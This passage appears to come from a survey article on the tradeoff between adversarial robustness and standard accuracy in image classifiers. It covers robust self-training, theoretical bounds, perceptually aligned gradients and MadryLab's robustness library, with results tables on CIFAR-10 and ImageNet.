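In the regression problem, robust self-training stays as close as possible to the standard model's predictions while giving the same answer to altered inputs. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, it produces weights of (0.9, 0.1, 1) and an error of 0.1, compared with 1 for the standard learner. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the standard model, and that its error under attack is no higher than its standard error.

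The method doesn't remove the tradeoff on CIFAR-10, but it does reduce it. These are the 2020 results at a budget of 8/255, in per cent. The methods in the lower half also used 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 91.8 | 58.5 |
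| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training with PGD gains 4.5 points of standard accuracy and 12.7 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training. This is strong evidence that much of the accuracy loss measured in 2018 was avoidable. The remaining loss is fairly measured against ordinary self-training, which used the same extra images and reached 96.4% standard accuracy. On that basis, the gap in standard accuracy falls from 7.9 points to 4.6.

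The loss of standard accuracy also depends on which changes the adversary can make. Raghunathan and colleagues found no tradeoff for rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Training on the worst of ten random combinations raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Does the gap grow or shrink with more data?

Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in standard accuracy shrinks as the number of labelled images grows, which they took to suggest that it would disappear with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training sometimes improved standard accuracy when there were few images and reduced it when there were many.

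A theorem by Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, looks as if it could reconcile the two. They studied linear classifiers on two classes with normally distributed features, where a robust classifier uses a feature only if its average in the training data exceeds the budget. With very few examples, the averages are so noisy that many exceed the budget by chance, and the standard and robust classifiers behave alike. With somewhat more data, the robust classifier often discards useful features, and a gap opens between the two classifiers. If the true averages exceed the budget, the gap closes again once there is enough data to show this. If the budget exceeds all of the true averages, the gap keeps growing towards a fixed limit.

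On this account, Tsipras and colleagues might have seen the rise and Raghunathan and colleagues the fall. But the gap in the theorem is never negative, so it can't explain why adversarial training helped in 2018 when images were few. It is also a gap in a linear loss, not in accuracy. (Raghunathan and colleagues credit the rise and fall to Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, but that paper is about the robust model's own error. Against a weak adversary this error simply falls with more data. It falls, rises and falls again when the budget is a little below the signal.)

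The experiments may conflict less than they seem to. The benefit with few images was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10, the only dataset on which Raghunathan and colleagues varied the amount of data. They also trained on an equal mix of clean and altered images and used budgets of at most 2/255, because their small network couldn't fit the altered images at larger ones. The loss of accuracy is small at such budgets. For example, at 1/255 on the full dataset, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy only from 94.63% to 94.15%. A gap that shrinks with more data in that range is weak evidence that the much larger gap at 8/255 would also close.

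### Whether the label should stay the same

The usual definition of robustness requires a classifier to give the same answer when an input is moved any distance within a fixed budget. Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, object that the correct answer may itself change within that distance. Suppose positive numbers should be labelled +1 and negative ones −1, and the budget is 0.03. A classifier that is always right still counts as non-robust at 0.01, because the adversary can move that input to −0.02, where the correct label is −1. They propose a budget that adapts to the data around each input. They prove that, when labels depend only on the input, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on copies altered within such a budget still approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

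This objection applies to the 2018 task. After the attack, an input typically has weak features that point clearly to the wrong label. Among unaltered inputs with such features, that label is correct by odds of more than a million to one, with the numbers used earlier (*p* = 0.95, 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03). The Bayes-optimal classifier therefore chooses the label that such an input would almost always have if it were unaltered, and it counts as non-robust only because the task keeps the original label after the attack.

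The objection is much less convincing for photographs. If a person still sees a dog after the change, "dog" is still the right answer, even if the pixel statistics are now much more typical of a cat. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the changes are too small to alter what a picture shows, so few of the failures would stop counting as failures under an adaptive budget.

### How far robust training moves the boundary

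In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) assume that classes overlap and place no limit on the classifier's complexity. With two classes, the Bayes-optimal classifier puts its boundary where both labels are equally likely, but the classifier with the best robust accuracy may put it elsewhere. They prove that, within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it may have corners.

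They call this "geometric accuracy", but it is a distance, not a share of correct answers. A boundary can move a long way through a region with no images without reducing accuracy. Under their assumptions, a small move should reduce accuracy very little, because it changes the answer only where the two labels are almost equally likely. Moving the boundary by a distance *t* therefore adds an error of order *t*². For a smooth boundary, the loss of standard accuracy is then of order ε².

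The result requires that the data have continuous densities, that these vary gradually near the boundary, and that the difference between the classes grows at least in proportion to the distance from it. The 2018 task doesn't meet these conditions, because its first feature takes only +1 and −1 and so has no density. Blurring that feature slightly would give it a density, but the two results still wouldn't conflict, because the new bound describes a fixed task as the budget shrinks towards zero, with a constant that depends on the task, while Theorem 2.1 requires a budget of at least 2η.

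The bound may rule out little for real images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Multiplying that by a budget of 0.031 gives about 95, while no two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01, the bound rules nothing out. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but to guarantee the result for CIFAR-10, the number of images would need to be thousands of digits long.

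This theorem and the one by Yang and colleagues both suggest that robustness need not reduce accuracy much, but their assumptions can't both hold for photographs. Yang and colleagues assume empty space between the classes, while Morris and colleagues assume that images occur with positive density everywhere, including at the boundary.

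## Gradients that people can read, and the library built to use them

Tsipras and colleagues found that people can see much more easily which parts of a picture influence a model's answer if the model is robust. This advantage has nothing to do with attacks, and it holds whether or not the loss of accuracy is inherent. Their three demonstrations all use the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. PGD follows the same gradient.

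"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" first shows the gradients as images, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest. The images look like random noise for standard models, but for robust models they trace the edges and shapes of the object in the input picture.

Next, they ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they raised the ℓ2 budget from 1 to 40. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a budget of 1 changes each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps, while a budget of 40 changes it by about 26, which is easy to see. PGD was set to raise the loss without targeting a particular class. The result looks like a noisy copy of the original when the model is standard, but often looks like a picture of a different class when the model is robust.

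This result also makes it less likely that the robustness is an illusion. Some networks seem robust only because their gradients are useless to an attacker, so PGD fails where a better attack would succeed. Following the gradients of these robust networks, however, changed the images in meaningful ways.

The third demonstration blends the original picture with the altered one in varying proportions, producing plausible intermediate images between the two classes. The two pictures line up because the altered one started out as the original, which avoids the double image that blending unrelated photographs usually leaves. Tsipras and colleagues compared these blends to those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing against a classifier. They conjectured that the resemblance comes from the nested maximisation and minimisation in both kinds of training.

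Tsipras and colleagues explain the readable gradients by noting that people ignore small changes to pixels. Adversarial training makes a network ignore them too, so it should rely on features closer to the ones people use. This is plausible but incomplete, because a network can ignore these changes without using those features. For example, a network that gives every picture the same label ignores all small changes, but its gradients are useless. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory", and the evidence consisted of pictures for readers to judge.

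### Where the effect comes from

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) introduced the effect's usual name, perceptually aligned gradients, in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, which tested whether the effect needs adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging a network's outputs over many randomly noised copies of the input. They trained the network on noisy images but not on adversarial ones.

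They ran PGD on ImageNet pictures with the same ℓ2 budget of 40, this time targeting a chosen class, and the results again resembled that class. With little smoothing noise, PGD scattered fragments of the target class across the picture, but with more noise it tended to produce a single coherent object. Pictures built from scratch were less convincing. For example, a solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes.

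This evidence is also purely visual, but it counts against the GAN conjecture because training on random noise involves no adversary. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives the result some mathematical support by deriving a gradient-alignment term from the loss for training on noisy images.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed an explanation for readable gradients in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Realistic images are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels, and they form something like a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all images. A small change can move an image along this surface, so it stays realistic, or off it, as random noise mostly does. The paper argues that gradients become readable when a model is much less sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it.

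For very small changes the link is exact. A change *u* alters the model's output *f* by about ∇*f*(*x*)·*u*. If *u* is random noise of equal strength in every direction, and *u*<sub>off</sub> is the part of it perpendicular to the surface, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\approx\frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

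The left side is the share of the model's sensitivity that is off the surface, and the right side is the share of the squared gradient that points off it. When both are near zero, following the gradient keeps the picture realistic.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a network needs some sensitivity along the surface to distinguish dogs from cats. It can lose sensitivity off the surface without losing accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of robust training. As they put more weight on robustness, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant.

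They also measured the gradients instead of judging them by eye, comparing each one with the direction in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, would change the picture to make it more probable. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. As robustness increased further, the models became less sensitive along the surface too, and their accuracy dropped steeply. This fits the objection above, since a model that responds to too little has nothing useful in its gradients.

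Off-surface robustness is a good explanation of the readable gradients, although Srinivas and colleagues have no proof that robust training must produce it. It doesn't fully explain the tradeoff, because losing sensitivity to changes that never occur in real images should not reduce accuracy. In the 2018 paper's constructed task, the weak features vary in every direction, so none of those directions is off the surface, but a robust classifier still has to ignore them. Real robust models probably lose sensitivity to some useful features as well as to changes that never occur in real images.

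### Do readable gradients make a model robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction. They trained networks only on unaltered images, but added a penalty for gradients that pointed the wrong way:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\lambda\sum_{c}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\,g_c(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here *f<sub>c</sub>* is the network's score for class *c*, *g<sub>c</sub>* is a reference gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The simplest references pointed from the image towards an average picture of class *c*, or towards one arbitrary picture of it. A more principled reference came from a diffusion model. These are the results for a ResNet-18, a common network design, on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

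| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned to one picture per class | 79.46 | 46.63 | 13.50 |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned to a diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |

Aligning the gradients therefore gave the network most of the robustness of adversarial training without showing it a single attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, twice the budget in adversarial training, the network aligned to a diffusion model did better, with 30.43% robust accuracy against 18.81%. But it lost 15 points of standard accuracy, compared with 7 for adversarial training, so on this network the method doesn't escape the tradeoff. (The picture was better for a vision transformer, a different network design,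 where alignment raised standard accuracy from 80.51% to 85.75%. Ganz and colleagues suggest that this large network needed the extra constraint because CIFAR-10 is small.)

It is less clear that readability itself helps. Pointing every "cat" gradient at the same arbitrary cat picture only crudely matches what people find meaningful, but still gives 46.63% robust accuracy. Some of the robustness may come from gradients that point in a consistent direction across nearby images, whether or not a person can read them.

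*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the fact that the smallest ℓ2 change that takes an image *x* to a linear boundary *w*·*x* + α = 0 is |*w*·*x* + α| / ‖*w*‖. If α is zero, this is the length of *x* times the absolute cosine of the angle between *x* and the gradient *w*. For an image of a given length, the distance to the boundary therefore depends only on that angle, and it is greatest when the gradient lines up with the image.

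### Whether the gradients show what the model uses

A gradient can look sensible and still be misleading about what a model relies on. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this by ranking each image's pixels by gradient size. They then made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, and trained a new network on each. If large gradients mark the important pixels, the network trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

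For standard models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. For robust models, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, and their advantage grew with the training budget.

This test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image mattered. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 placed at random above or below a meaningless pattern. Both standard and robust models reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers, so they relied on the digit. The robust models' gradients highlighted only the digit, but the standard models' highlighted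 the pattern as well.

When the digit was always on top, the standard models' gradients highlighted it correctly. Their gradients therefore seem to mark every place where a digit could appear, even where the current image has none. Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks with one hidden layer. These experiments support the claim that adversarial training makes gradients more informative about the model much better than attractive pictures do.

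Another weakness of standard models is that adding the same function of the image to every class score can completely change the scores' gradients while leaving the probabilities unchanged. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites this as a reason to guide an image generator with an adversarially trained classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to find realistic changes to a picture that would alter a classifier's answer. Both papers use the 2018 finding, and neither depends on the robust model being the most accurate.

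### From gradients to representations

The MIT group extended the finding in several papers. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues studied a network's representation of an image, meaning the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. They could easily make two completely different pictures have almost the same representation in a standard model.

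They could recover a picture from a robust model's representation of it. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the representation matched that of a chosen photograph. The result resembled the photograph, even when the object belonged to a class that was not in the training data. They could also add a recognisable feature, such as stripes, to almost any picture by raising a single number in the representation. The robust model's representation was more meaningful than the standard model's, although its standard accuracy on Restricted ImageNet was lower, at 92.39% compared with 98.01%.

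In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used the gradients to make and edit pictures. To generate a dog, they started from a blurry random image with the average colours and layout of dog pictures, then ran PGD to raise the "dog" score. The same method filled in missing regions and turned horses into zebras and rough sketches into realistic animals.

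The ImageNet pictures from Santurkar and colleagues had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. This score uses a separate classifier to rate generated images, and higher is better. The pictures did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. This measure compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which can also push the scoring classifier towards confident answers. The Fréchet Inception Distance is therefore probably the fairer measure. Still, the pictures were recognisable, which is remarkable for a classifier with only 45% accuracy.

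Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested a more practical benefit of robust models in transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one large dataset for a different task. When they kept each network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representations, robust models had higher average accuracy than standard models on all 12 datasets. Robust models might have been expected to do worse, because they are less accurate on ImageNet and more accurate ImageNet models had generally transferred better. On CIFAR-10, robust models reached 95.50% and standard models 81.29%. Retraining the whole network narrowed that gap to 98.70% against 97.72%, and standard models did slightly better on two of the 12 datasets.

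These results depend on choosing the right budget for each dataset. The best ℓ2 budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, but around ten times smaller for the others. Salman and colleagues suggest that small CIFAR images contain no fine detail for robust training to destroy because they have to be enlarged for an ImageNet network. When they first shrank the images in all the datasets to CIFAR size, the results became much more alike. Among models trained with a budget of 3, those with higher standard accuracy on ImageNet transferred better to CIFAR-10.

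### The robustness library

Attacking a model, visualising its features and inverting its representations all require a search for an image that makes some quantity large or small. MadryLab's *robustness package*, a Python library that Engstrom, Ilyas, Santurkar and Tsipras released in 2019, uses one routine for all of them. It wraps a network so that a single call runs PGD on an image and returns the altered image along with the network's output:

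```python
output, new_image = model(image, label, make_adv=True, **settings)
```

The settings include the norm, the budget, the step size and the number of steps. They also determine whether the search moves towards the given label or away from it. Another setting, `custom_loss`, replaces the usual loss with any function the user writes, which turns the attack into a different tool. Engstrom and colleagues used these settings on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet:

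| Purpose | What the search does | ℓ2 budget | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring robust accuracy | Raises the loss for the correct label | 3 | 20 |
| Feature visualisation | Raises one number in the representation | 1,000 | 200 |
| Inversion | Reduces the distance to a chosen representation | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A budget of 1,000 imposes no limit, because two colour images of 224 × 224 pixels can't be more than about 388 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The same code runs on standard models, but the pictures it produces usually look meaningless.

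The library came with trained models, which spared other researchers the cost of adversarial training on ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness (Python Library)*, list these accuracies for the ℓ∞ models, in per cent. Where they give two results for an attack, the table shows the lower one:

| Budget in the test | Ordinary training | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
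| 0 (standard accuracy) | 76.13 | 62.42 | 47.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.03 | 33.38 | 33.03 |
| 8/255 | 0.01 | 12.73 | 19.52 |
| 16/255 | 0.01 | 1.37 | 4.82 |

Robust training lowers standard accuracy much more here than on CIFAR-10. Training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 lowers it by another 14.5 points without improving accuracy against attacks of 4/255, so it only makes sense for someone who expects stronger attacks.

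The code for the 2018 paper is in a separate MadryLab repository, *robust-features-code* (2018), where most files date from 6 June 2018, a week after the paper first appeared. But three of the library's four original authors also wrote the 2018 paper, and the manual for *robustness* uses Restricted ImageNet as a training example. The image synthesis paper, one of the projects listed in the library's documentation, explicitly builds on the 2018 gradient finding. It is reasonable to infer that the finding shaped the library, but this isn't stated in the documentation, which describes a general tool that the lab used in almost all its projects, including those without adversarial training.

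One of those projects was BREEDS, a 2020 benchmark by Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry that tests how well classifiers perform under shifts within a class. For example, a classifier might be trained to recognize dogs using some breeds and then tested on others. Like Restricted ImageNet, BREEDS groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes, and the library includes a guide to building such datasets. Researchers outside the lab also used the library's resources, including Shah and colleagues, who took ImageNet-10 from it.

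Active development of the robustness library has probably stopped, since MadryLab's documentation lists no project newer than BREEDS and gives no maintenance status. But the lab has continued to share robust models. In July 2023, Salman uploaded those from the transfer learning paper to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models*.
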